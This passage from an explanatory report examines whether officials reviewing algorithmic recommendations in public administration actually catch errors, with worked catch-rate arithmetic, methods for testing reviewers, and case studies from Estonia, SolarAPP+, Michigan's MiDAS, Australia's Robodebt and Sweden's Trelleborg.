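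## Whether officials catch the machine's errors

Most of these laws assume that an official who reviews a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Policymakers in the United States assume the same, but the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that the assumption needs much closer scrutiny. The value of a review depends on how many of the software's errors the official corrects and how many sound recommendations the official wrongly changes. The announcements about PlanAssist give only the share of reports that officers left unchanged, and neither of these figures.

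### Reviewing 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An officer reviews them all, catches 40% of the errors and also overturns 1% of the sound recommendations. If *N* is the number of recommendations, *E* the number of wrong ones, *d* the share of errors the officer catches and *f* the share of sound recommendations the officer overturns, then

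$$\text{errors left} = E(1-d) + f(N-E)$$

The officer leaves 30 of the tool's 50 errors and adds 9.5 new ones, for a total of about 40, which is fewer than the tool makes alone. An officer who catches only 10% leaves 45 and adds the same 9.5, for a total of about 55, which is more than if the authority had sent out the recommendations unread.

With these figures, review starts to help once the officer catches more than 19% of the errors. The break-even point rises steeply as the tool gets better.

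| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors left if the officer catches 40% | Errors left if the officer catches 10% | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 158 | 233 | 3% |
| 50 | 40 | 55 | 19% |
| 10 | 16 | 19 | 99% |

If a tool errs ten times in 1,000, this officer, who overturns one sound recommendation in 100, would have to catch nearly every error just to avoid making the results worse. Reviewing a very accurate tool makes sense only if officers hardly ever overrule it without good reason. If they overturned only one sound recommendation in 1,000, they would break even by catching about 10% of the tool's errors.

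The calculation treats every recommendation as either right or wrong, which suits rule-based decisions, such as student grants, better than discretionary ones, such as permission for a loft conversion. In discretionary cases, an officer who replaces one lawful outcome with another has not necessarily made a mistake, so overturning a correct recommendation may do less damage. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although an officer who catches only a few may well catch the most serious ones.

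### Automation bias and selective adherence

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the software raised no alert, as when a planning officer overlooks a protected tree that the draft doesn't mention. In an error of commission, the official follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for instance by approving an extension when a letter in the file shows that the drawings misplace the boundary.

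Selective adherence means accepting advice when it fits one's prior views and doubting it when it doesn't. A caseworker who expects foreign-born jobseekers to struggle might immediately accept a poor score for one of them but double-check the same score for someone born locally.

Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, and whether they follow a prediction more when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. The second also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a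 prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert to biased advice.

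These results give limited reassurance about automation bias. They show that people trusted an algorithm no more than an expert, but people who trusted both too much would produce the same result. The participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas a planning officer first has to find evidence such as the letter about the boundary.

Selective adherence would produce unfair results even if the tool erred equally across groups. Suppose a tool wrongly gives poor scores to 50 jobseekers in each of two groups. If caseworkers correct 40% of these errors in one group and 20% in the other, 30 people in the first group and 40 in the second keep a wrong score, a difference that an audit of the software alone would not detect.

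### Following too much and overruling badly

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most of the research shows people can't reliably do what the policies require.

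Some officials follow the machine too readily. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Others make decisions worse by overruling it. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

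Experiments with prediction tasks found a similar weakness. An algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people tend to depart from it in the wrong cases. A caseworker who sees a score may therefore predict more accurately than one who doesn't, but less accurately than the score alone. The Swedish caseworkers in Rambjer's study fit this pattern, since their changes removed most of the profiling tool's small advantage over chance.

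An evaluation of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, however, found that staff overrode many of its errors. They had the details of the reported concern as well as the score, so they could notice when the two didn't match. A caseworker who sees only the category "too far away" has much less information to check it against.

Green's conclusion seems too broad for planning and employment casework. Much of the evidence comes from American courts, policing and experiments with lay people, and all of it predates current language models. A judge who detains someone against a tool's advice may be considering something the tool doesn't measure, such as a victim's fear, although that would be unlikely to explain the racial gap. But Green is right that lawmakers have treated human review as a safeguard without checking that it works.

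### How often caseworkers overrule a score

Clerks using Poland's three-category profiling system could accept or reject its result. Early statistics showed them rejecting it in just under 1 case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The override rate alone sets an upper limit on how many errors officials can have caught. Clerks changed the system's grouping for just under 1 in 100 jobseekers, or fewer than ten in every 1,000. If the system had put 50 of those 1,000 in the wrong group, the clerks would have corrected fewer than 20% of the errors, even if every change was right.

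But the official count may leave out some of the clerks' corrections. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm so rarely overruled it. One reason was that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk who thinks a man is in the wrong group could ask him a question again and enter an answer that puts him in the group the clerk wants. The system would then record no override.

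These workarounds may help the person at the counter, but they make the records less reliable. The ministry would see that staff almost never dispute the tool, and anyone who later trained a model on the data would be using answers that clerks had adjusted to get a result.

Swedish caseworkers overrode their tool's recommendation far more often, in 13.5% of cases, but on balance their changes made the sorting worse. Frequent overrides therefore aren't evidence of good checking either. No comparable figure from normal use exists for Austria, because its employment service never got beyond a voluntary pilot.

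### What lowers the catch rate

Earlier research on weak oversight concentrated on the limits of human attention. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), another study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also affect how well frontline staff can oversee it. This is more hopeful, because managers can change a caseload more easily than they can change human psychology.

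Polish clerks rarely overruled the system, mainly because they didn't have time to consider most decisions in detail. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025), the public policy school where Green teaches.

A made-up example shows how much a target can affect the catch rate. Suppose an officer can read a whole file in 40 minutes and catch 90% of the errors, or skim the draft in five minutes and catch 10%. With 30 cases to finish in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the officer can read eight or nine files in full and must skim the drafts for the rest, catching about 33% of errors overall. If a manager raises the target to 60 cases, the officer can read only about four files in full, and the catch rate falls to about 16%. That is below the 19% needed to break even in the earlier example, so the review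 now does more harm than good.

Officials who disagree with the system usually have to justify their decision. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it takes a written reason and perhaps an awkward talk with a supervisor. Polish clerks feared repercussions if someone later questioned their decision. A clerk with that fear who is 60% sure that the system is wrong may still accept its result, because the software's error is easier to excuse than her own.

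The Polish ministry helped create this problem. It wanted staff to have the final say, but it also wanted local offices to make more standardised decisions, and a clerk who overruled the system worked against that aim. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises that people overseeing automated decisions should be able to act without fear of repercussions and have all the information they need (summarised in Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems*, 2025).

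**What the official sees** matters more now that language models write summaries and drafts. An officer who reads a 40-page file has to work out what it means. A one-page summary plausibly shifts the job to checking whether each statement matches its source, and this kind of check is better at catching a wrong date or a misquoted policy than an omission.

The size of this effect in casework is still unknown. Neither PlanAssist's developers nor Nevada's employment department has published what share of the errors in drafts officials catch. Extract's overall time saving is modest, which hints that checking takes substantial work.

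Explanations don't necessarily help officials catch errors. In experiments that Green cites, explanations did not make people better at using predictions and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones more. People who could see how a model worked were also worse at spotting its mistakes. These experiments mostly concerned predictions, so a citation that takes an officer to the right page of the local plan may be more useful than an explanation of a score. But a fluent paragraph of reasons could also lead a tired reader to agree too easily. Automation bias persisted even when people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

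**Loss of skill** happens more slowly. Green notes that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and erode the skills people need for it. A recruit who has only corrected drafts may never learn what a complete officer report contains. Results from a tool's first years can therefore overstate how well officials catch its errors, because those reviewers learned the job without it.

### Testing the reviewers

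Asking officials to judge before they see the advice is the most direct way to keep their view independent. Austria planned for advisers to interview jobseekers before assessing their chances, and Nevada's referees hear the witnesses before the software drafts a ruling. Neither has published a comparison showing that this order improves decisions. Reading the whole file first also uses up most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

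A planning department could reduce that burden by asking officers for brief notes instead of a full decision. After the site visit, and before opening the draft, the officer could write down a provisional outcome and the two most important facts. If the draft omits one of those facts, the officer has a good chance of noticing. The notes would also show how often officers change their minds after seeing the software's answer, which an override log can't show.

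Planting errors in drafts measures the catch rate directly. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A council could remove a relevant policy from some drafts and count how often officers put it back. With about 100 planted errors, it could measure a catch rate of 40% to within ten percentage points. Ten officers who each received two altered drafts a week would reach that number in five weeks.

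The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or officers will only learn to spot the fakes. Before a decision goes out, someone also has to remove any planted errors the officers missed. Using closed cases avoids the risk that one affects a decision, but officers may read differently if they know their answers will have no effect.

An authority needs **random full re-examination** to find out how often officers spoil sound recommendations, because planted errors don't show this. A second official decides a random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the draft or the first decision. A small sample gives little information. If 4% of final decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 contains two errors on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A sample of 400 would give an estimate of roughly 2 to 6%.

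At six hours a case, re-examining 400 householder applications would take 2,400 hours, or about one and a half full-time posts for a year. That is too much for one council, but the fifteen councils now using PlanAssist could share the work, at about 27 cases each. Working without the software would also help the second officers keep their skills.

**Logging overrides** requires few resources, but the log doesn't show whether a change was good or bad, and it would have missed the workarounds in Poland. Logging may also make staff more cautious. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a checklist for decision support in public casework, includes a worked example on compensation for parents who care for a disabled child at home. The risks it lists include caseworkers feeling monitored by the system and not engaging critically with its recommendations.

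Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be worse than keeping no log. Under some official guidance, a decision can count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often, which gives authorities a reason to encourage disagreement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a manager tells an officer to overturn 50, but the officer can recognise only 20 of the errors. To reach 50, the officer would also overturn 30 correct recommendations. Together with the 30 missed errors, that makes 60 wrong decisions instead of 50. It would be better to make accepting a recommendation take as much work as rejecting it, for example by asking in both cases for one sentence on the evidence that decided the matter.

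Green wants to move the burden from the official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs many overrides to be safe. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds that authorities need to keep testing whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such tests could leave the people affected worse off.

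This is a sensible standard, and planted errors and re-examined cases would supply much of the evidence it requires. Public approval can settle whether people want a tool, but councillors at a meeting can't know that officers miss 80% of omitted policies unless someone has measured it.

### Rationing overrides

If officials overrule the machine too often and in the wrong cases, an authority could cap the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a limited number of them. In its model, a default rule gives a scarce place to whichever of two households is worse off. The caseworker can override the rule and give the place to the other household if that one would benefit more, much as an employment service might choose the cleaner over the roofer. The caseworker has only *K* overrides for *T* decisions, so each one used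 leaves one fewer for later cases.

The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. Write *V*(*τ*, *k*) for the best total result a caseworker can expect with *τ* decisions and *k* overrides left. Then

$$\text{threshold} = V(\tau-1,\,k) - V(\tau-1,\,k-1)$$

This is how much better off the caseworker would be, from the next decision onwards, with the override still in hand.

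Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and one override. Half the time the default is already the best choice, and the other half an override would gain exactly ten extra nights in stable housing. Saving the override for the second decision is then worth five nights on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first decision if it would help there. Now suppose that, when an override would help, it gains only two nights nine times out of ten and 82 nights the tenth time. Saving it is still worth five nights on average, so a gain of two is no longer enough. The caseworker should now use the override on the first decision in only 5% of cases instead of 50%, because only a gain of 82 nights justifies it.

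Measuring gains in weeks instead of nights wouldn't change how often the caseworker should override, because the gain and the threshold would shrink together. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, this frequency depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. Waiting for cases with larger gains is worthwhile when a few cases matter far more than the rest, but not when the gains are all much alike.

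The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. The caseworkers had no scoring tool at the time, so the researchers reconstructed a default from 34 household characteristics using a decision tree, a short series of questions that leads to a predicted placement. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

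When places in transitional housing opened up, caseworkers became less likely to move households down to a shelter. Each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week lowered the odds of such a move by about 5%. The odds of any kind of override were also about 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may use up their discretion early in the week, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that Monday's cases may be different after a weekend with fewer staff.

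The records show that caseworkers' use of discretion changes with capacity. Because these caseworkers never saw a recommendation, the records can't show how people respond to software. An "override" may only mean that the caseworker had information the decision tree lacked. No one tested whether limiting overrides improves decisions.

In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, the officer who catches 40% of the errors makes about 30 changes, 20 of them right. Suppose a limit allows only 20 changes. If 17 of the officer's 20 most confident objections are right, the limit reduces the remaining errors from about 40 to 36. If the officer's confidence is unrelated to being right, the limit raises them to about 43. Green presents evidence that people struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, so the first result is hard to rely on.

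A strict limit on overrides would also conflict with the rule against fettering discretion, because a jobseeker with an unusual case has the same right to individual consideration after an official reaches the limit as before. An authority could more safely ask officials to get a colleague's opinion after a certain number of overrides, which would make them think about which objections matter without forbidding any.

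### What an imperfect reviewer still provides

Officials are needed for reasons besides correcting errors. English planning law gives the officer a power that software doesn't have, so the decision needs an officer even if the review is poor. People can also question the officer. A neighbour who wants to know why the council thought frosted glass would protect her privacy can ask the person who signed the report.

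This reply is strong, but the wrong person can end up being held answerable. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green objects that the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service similarly praised its profiling model as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics complained. A manager who gives a caseworker 60 files a day should have to justify that workload, even if the caseworker can explain why they signed a decision.

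The strongest part of the reply is hearing the citizen, because this can also help to correct errors. Suppose the tool again makes 50 wrong recommendations, and the authority tells each person the proposed outcome and the main facts behind it before deciding. If 30 of the 50 object and the official accepts 80% of those objections, the official corrects 24 errors, compared with 20 for the officer who catches 40% from the file alone. The people affected also supply facts that the draft doesn't contain, such as a hospital stay on the day of a missed meeting.

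Some of the remaining 26 people won't have understood the letter, or will have been too ill or too frightened to reply. Green makes a similar objection to rights that let people request a human review only after an automated decision, because many people lack the knowledge or means to use them. A caseworker who meets every jobseeker can notice that someone is struggling without waiting for a complaint, but only if the appointment is long enough for a conversation and the caseworker has the power to change the result.

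## Where governments removed the official from the decision

Some fully automated systems have run for years without a known scandal. Others produced thousands of wrong or unlawful decisions before anyone stopped them.

### Unemployment benefit in Estonia

Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund pays a benefit to insured people who lose their jobs. Software has granted it without an official since 25 October 2019 and refused it since 14 February 2023. Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann (2023), in *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration*, set out the three conditions. The applicant must have registered as unemployed, must have at least 12 months of insurance in the past 36, and must in general have lost the job involuntarily. (Estonia added a second, flat-rate benefit in 2026. These are the conditions for the older one.)

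The software takes all the facts from state registers. Employers have to record when and why a job ends, and a separate database counts the insured months. If a shop assistant is made redundant and has 14 insured months, the software grants the benefit. If she has 11, it refuses and gives the reason. The law allows no discretion in either case.

In *Renewal of the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund's information system*, Finestmedia, the company that built the system, reports monthly averages of 1,350 automated benefit decisions and 1,215 decisions to end a benefit because the person is no longer unemployed. It puts the automated share at nearly half. That is plausible, since the Fund (Töötukassa) made 33,185 decisions granting the benefit in 2024, and 1,350 a month comes to about 16,000 a year. Under the old system, a board member signed each package of decisions, and now a digital stamp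 does so. Someone signing a whole package was hardly considering each case, so little judgement was lost at that step.

Neither the Fund nor its supplier seems to have published an error rate or an appeal rate. Zolkin, who heads a unit at the Fund, and colleagues conclude that applicants can effectively use their right to contest a decision, but they infer this from the law and don't count any appeals.

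They also argue that the Fund needn't hear applicants first, because nothing an applicant says can change the data in the registers. This is convincing for insured months, but less so for the reason a job ended, because the employer enters it. An employer may record a resignation when the worker remembers being told to resign or be fired. She can then give her account only by challenging the refusal, and a mistaken refusal can leave her unable to pay the rent. The Fund did limit this risk for the first three years by automating only approvals, where a mistake costs the state some money.

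### Instant permits for solar panels

American homeowners who want solar panels usually need a permit from their city or county, whose staff check the plans against building, electrical and fire codes. SolarAPP+ does this check automatically. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, since renamed NLR) led its development. As NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis* explains, the installer enters the details of the system, and the software compares them with requirements taken from national model codes. A design that complies gets its permit at once. The software also produces a checklist for the inspector who later visits the house to check that the installation matches the permit.

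SolarAPP+ handled 37,393 permits in 2024, and 264 local authorities were using or piloting it, according to NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026). A typical project got through permitting and inspection 12 business days sooner than one on the traditional route. Staff saved around 18,400 hours, or about half an hour per permit, so nearly all of those 12 days must have been waiting time, as in English planning.

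The number of permits roughly doubled from the 18,906 that NREL counted for 2023. But the software's share of all solar permits in the participating places stayed at about 43%, which suggests that the growth came mainly from more authorities joining. Staff still handle more than half of the solar permits in those places.

Estonia has no public measure of errors, but inspections provide a rough one for SolarAPP+. In 2021 data from seven authorities, SolarAPP+ projects failed about 17% of inspections, compared with 27% for traditional projects, although NREL did not find the difference significant. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2022 Data)* found that they failed about 28% less often than traditional projects. These results are fairly good evidence that the software isn't much worse than people at reviewing plans. They don't prove that it is better, because inspections also catch bad workmanship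 and installers may choose the software for their simplest roofs.

The Estonian benefit and the American permit suit full automation for similar reasons. The facts are already in a fixed form, programmers can write the conditions as code, and each system covers one narrow kind of decision. Officials also still have a role. An Estonian applicant can challenge a refusal, an installer whose design doesn't fit the software can apply in the traditional way, and an inspector visits the finished roof. A loft conversion in England is almost as standard a project as a set of solar panels, but an inspector couldn't use a checklist to decide whether a dormer harms the neighbour's privacy.

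### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan spent $47 million on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, for its unemployment insurance agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system issued findings of fraud, most without human review. Fraud is much harder to code than a requirement such as 12 months of insurance, because it depends on whether someone misled the agency on purpose. MiDAS could detect that two records didn't match, but not the reason for the mismatch.

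Northern Express describes a claimant, Martin, who had a part-time job and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she earned $120 one week and $200 the next (invented figures), she would have reported $160 for each. Both weeks would look false, although the total was right. MiDAS classified her reports as fraudulent. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

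Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the procedure from court documents and interviews with lawyers. After flagging someone, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the person's mailbox on the benefits website, which they may have had no reason to check, and gave them 10 days to answer. A letter announcing the fraud charge followed. After the 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

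Internal records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also point to a major problem with importing data, so MiDAS often accused people on incomplete information.

Appeals could have exposed the wrongful fraud findings early. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time.

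Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in total. The state then re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the famous 93% error rate, which is the share of re-examined accusations that were false. The computer had decided these cases alone, according to Associated Press (2017). The rate doesn't measure how often MiDAS was wrong about the claimants it didn't accuse. The false findings come to about 950 for every month the system ran.

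In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement in a class action over the wider damage.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and claimed money back from people who had received benefits. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight, but the tax data gave only a yearly total, so the system spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* explains that the system compared these averages with the reported income and issued a debt notice without human oversight if the comparison suggested an overpayment.

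A simplified benefit with invented amounts shows what goes wrong. The full payment is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. For a fortnightly income *y* above that amount,

$$\text{benefit} = \max\bigl(0,\; 600 - 0.5\,(y - 100)\bigr)$$

A cook has no work from July to December. She correctly reports an income of zero and receives A$600 for each of 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, and she stops claiming. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year. At that income the formula gives a benefit of only A$150, so she seems to have received A$450 too much each time:

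$$13 \times (600 - 150) = 5{,}850$$

The scheme would send her a bill for A$5,850, and she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right total for someone who claimed all year and earned between A$300 and A$500 every fortnight, because the benefit falls by the same 50 cents per dollar throughout that range. It can produce a false debt for people who claimed for only part of the year, and for people who earned enough in some fortnights to reduce the benefit to zero. Casual and seasonal workers are often in one of these positions, and they are also likely to need a benefit between jobs.

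A mismatch would have been a reasonable ground for asking to see payslips, but under Robodebt it was enough to create a debt unless the recipient could disprove the average. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Some recipients had a marker on their file that was supposed to exclude them or get them more help, but the markers often lapsed.

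When people appealed, a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued for years because the government didn't apply those rulings to everyone else's debts. Officials also ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, according to evidence reported by The New Daily (2023).

The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that a class action settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020 and that the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government had collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them. In the preface to the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023),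 Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable", though the software presumably did the arithmetic correctly.

### Sanctions for jobseekers in Sweden and Australia

In 2018 and 2019 it emerged that Sweden's employment service had issued wrongful automated decisions against jobseekers, though reliable counts are hard to find. *Arbetsförmedlingens automatiska beslut om sanktioner* (2020), a review by the unemployment insurance inspectorate (IAF), describes how the service automated its sanctions. A unit at the service receives reports that a jobseeker may have broken the rules, and decides whether to issue a warning or suspend the person's benefit. If the jobseeker sends information within the reply period, an official handles the case. Otherwise, software may decide it in a batch with many others.

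Sending only disputed cases to officials is a sensible use of their time. But some jobseekers don't reply to the letter because they are ill or haven't understood it, so officials may miss the people who most need their help.

The service also uses software to choose which activity reports, where jobseekers list what they have done to find work, staff should review. WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022) reports that manual review took 116 full-time staff in 2020, and that reviewing every report would have taken 163. It also credits sanctions with raising the average number of jobs people applied for from under four a month in January 2018 to over six in September 2021. The number of applications is a questionable measure of success, because a jobseeker threatened with a sanction can easily send two more that have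 little chance of succeeding.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets jobseekers tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. People who miss tasks can get demerit points, and those with enough points enter a "penalty zone", where their payments can stop (InnovationAus, *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*). Officials originally had to reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to meet their obligations. From April 2022, new legislation required an official to consider the person's circumstances first, but the framework's software was not changed to match.

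Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* reports that the decision to cancel payments had changed from rule-bound to discretionary, but the system kept cancelling them as soon as an officer recorded a failure. An official was therefore involved in each case, but only to record the failure, such as another missed appointment, without considering whether the person should lose their income.

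AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that the system cancelled payments to 964 people in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that these cancellations were unlawful and that the employment department had never developed a legally required safeguard for automated technology. The Ombudsman's August 2025 report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, also mentions another 45 automated cancellations under a different provision, which the authorities paused in September 2024.

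In its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations. That December, the Ombudsman published a second investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), into how the authorities were correcting the cancellations and how they oversee decisions by employment service providers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR commits to removing automated decisions where the law requires it and to compensating people who suffered from an unlawful cancellation.

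Compensation will depend partly on the person's circumstances at the time, including whether they still needed the payment. This is defensible, because an official who had considered those circumstances would have cancelled some of these payments anyway. It also means the department has to reconstruct, years later, the circumstances an official should have asked about before the money stopped.

### Trelleborg's robot

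Trelleborg, a Swedish city of about 40,000 people, is harder to classify as a success or a failure. In 2017 it became the country's first municipality to introduce fully automated decisions in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020). The software, named Ernst and presented as a digital co-worker, processes applications for financial assistance from people who can't support themselves. Part of each decision is arithmetic, because a national scale sets the standard amounts, but other parts require judgement, such as whether an unusual expense is reasonable.

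Schlyter (2018), slides from the municipality, seems to show that software did the calculation in 63 to 79% of cases in a given month, but made the decision and the payment in 26 to 37%. If so, officials still decided about two thirds of the cases, often after software had done the calculation.

The municipality reported large gains. Handling time fell from ten days to one, according to a case study published by the OECD. The slides show that spending on assistance fell by 11% between 2016 and 2017, from 39.2 to 34.9 million kronor, while the number of people who left assistance for work or study rose by 22%, from 369 to 450. UiPath, the software's supplier, probably relied on that increase when it claimed in *RPA in the Public Sector* that the city helped 22% more people.

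The faster decisions are easy to credit to the software, but the other gains are harder to attribute because Trelleborg changed much else about the service. It promised applicants "a meeting today and a decision tomorrow" and began to emphasise self-sufficiency over the right to assistance. Either change could have got more people into work, and so could a good year for local employers. Lower spending could also mean that some people entitled to help didn't get it, and the published figures can't rule this out.

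Researchers have reached mixed conclusions about this kind of automation. Ranerup and Henriksen, in *Digital Discretion*, found that it improved how officials in Swedish social services used their discretion. Social workers' worries about the "Trelleborg model" led their union to commission a study, Svensson (2019). A later project covered five municipalities that had automated parts of the work. Drawing on interviews from 2020 and 2022, Svensson (2023) doubts in *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst* that they achieved the efficiency they had hoped for, because the technology itself took up a lot of resources.

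Kaun (2020) recounts how a journalist asked to see Ernst's source code under the Swedish principle that official documents are public. The dispute went to an appeal court, where the journalist won, and other reporters then requested the code too. They learned little from it about how the city decided cases. Nobody had checked the files before release, and they contained names and personal identity numbers, so the city exposed the data of hundreds of people.

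In Spain, the transparency group Civio, which produced *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, fought for six years to see the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who is eligible for a subsidy on electricity bills. The Supreme Court ordered the code's release in 2025. Civio had already shown in 2019, without the full code, that BOSCO was rejecting people who qualified. Disclosing a program's code can help people find more errors, but anyone who can compare its decisions with the law can find some before the code is released.

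Other Swedish municipalities automated less than Trelleborg did. By the end of 2019, 17 had automated the handling of financial assistance and more than a hundred planned to, according to Score (2021), a research centre at Stockholm University. Score says the software collects information from other systems, does the calculations and then proposes a decision, which makes it decision support. Municipalities had a legal reason to stop there, since they couldn't clearly delegate decisions to software until the 2022 amendment. Kaun also asked Swedish public agencies about automated decisions, and only 15 of the 213 that replied reported making any.

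### What an official would have changed

The failures in Michigan and Australia had several causes, and a missing official was only one of them.

| Cause | MiDAS | Robodebt | Australian cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Averaged wages in many cases | Averaged income | Cancelled without considering circumstances |
| Bad data | Faulty import | Yearly totals used for fortnights | None reported |
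| Missing hearing | Questionnaire in a mailbox few people checked | Letters that some people couldn't answer | No one considered the person's situation first |
| Reversed burden of proof | Claimants had to explain a mismatch | Recipients had to disprove an average | Not the main problem |
| No working appeal | Poor notice, so deadlines passed | Rulings didn't stop the scheme | Any appeal came after the payment had stopped |

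An official told to average people's income would have raised the same false debts, though more slowly. There is some evidence for this from Michigan, which also re-examined 28,000 fraud cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Associated Press put the share overturned at about 44%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

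The computer and the staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the fall from 93% to 47.5% doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But a process that involves staff and still gets almost half of its fraud findings wrong is terrible, and staff offer little protection against a bad rule when they apply it themselves.

Programmers could have fixed some of these problems without bringing back an official. If Robodebt had raised debts only when it had the person's income for each fortnight, the cook would never have received a bill. The Australian cancellations needed an official because the law required someone to consider the jobseeker's circumstances. A hearing also needs someone who can understand a person's reply, such as Martin's explanation that her employer paid her every two weeks.

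Most of these systems used coded rules, so they are evidence about removing officials rather than about modern AI. A current language model could probably have understood Martin's explanation and might have cleared her in minutes. But it couldn't have cleared her if she never saw the questionnaire, and it would have sent the cook the same bill if the government had told it to average her income.

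## Arguments for and against automating complex decisions

Few people now defend the systems in Michigan and Australia. The serious case for automating complex decisions starts with two faults in the ordinary process. People wait weeks for a decision, and the outcome depends partly on which official handles the case.

### What waiting costs

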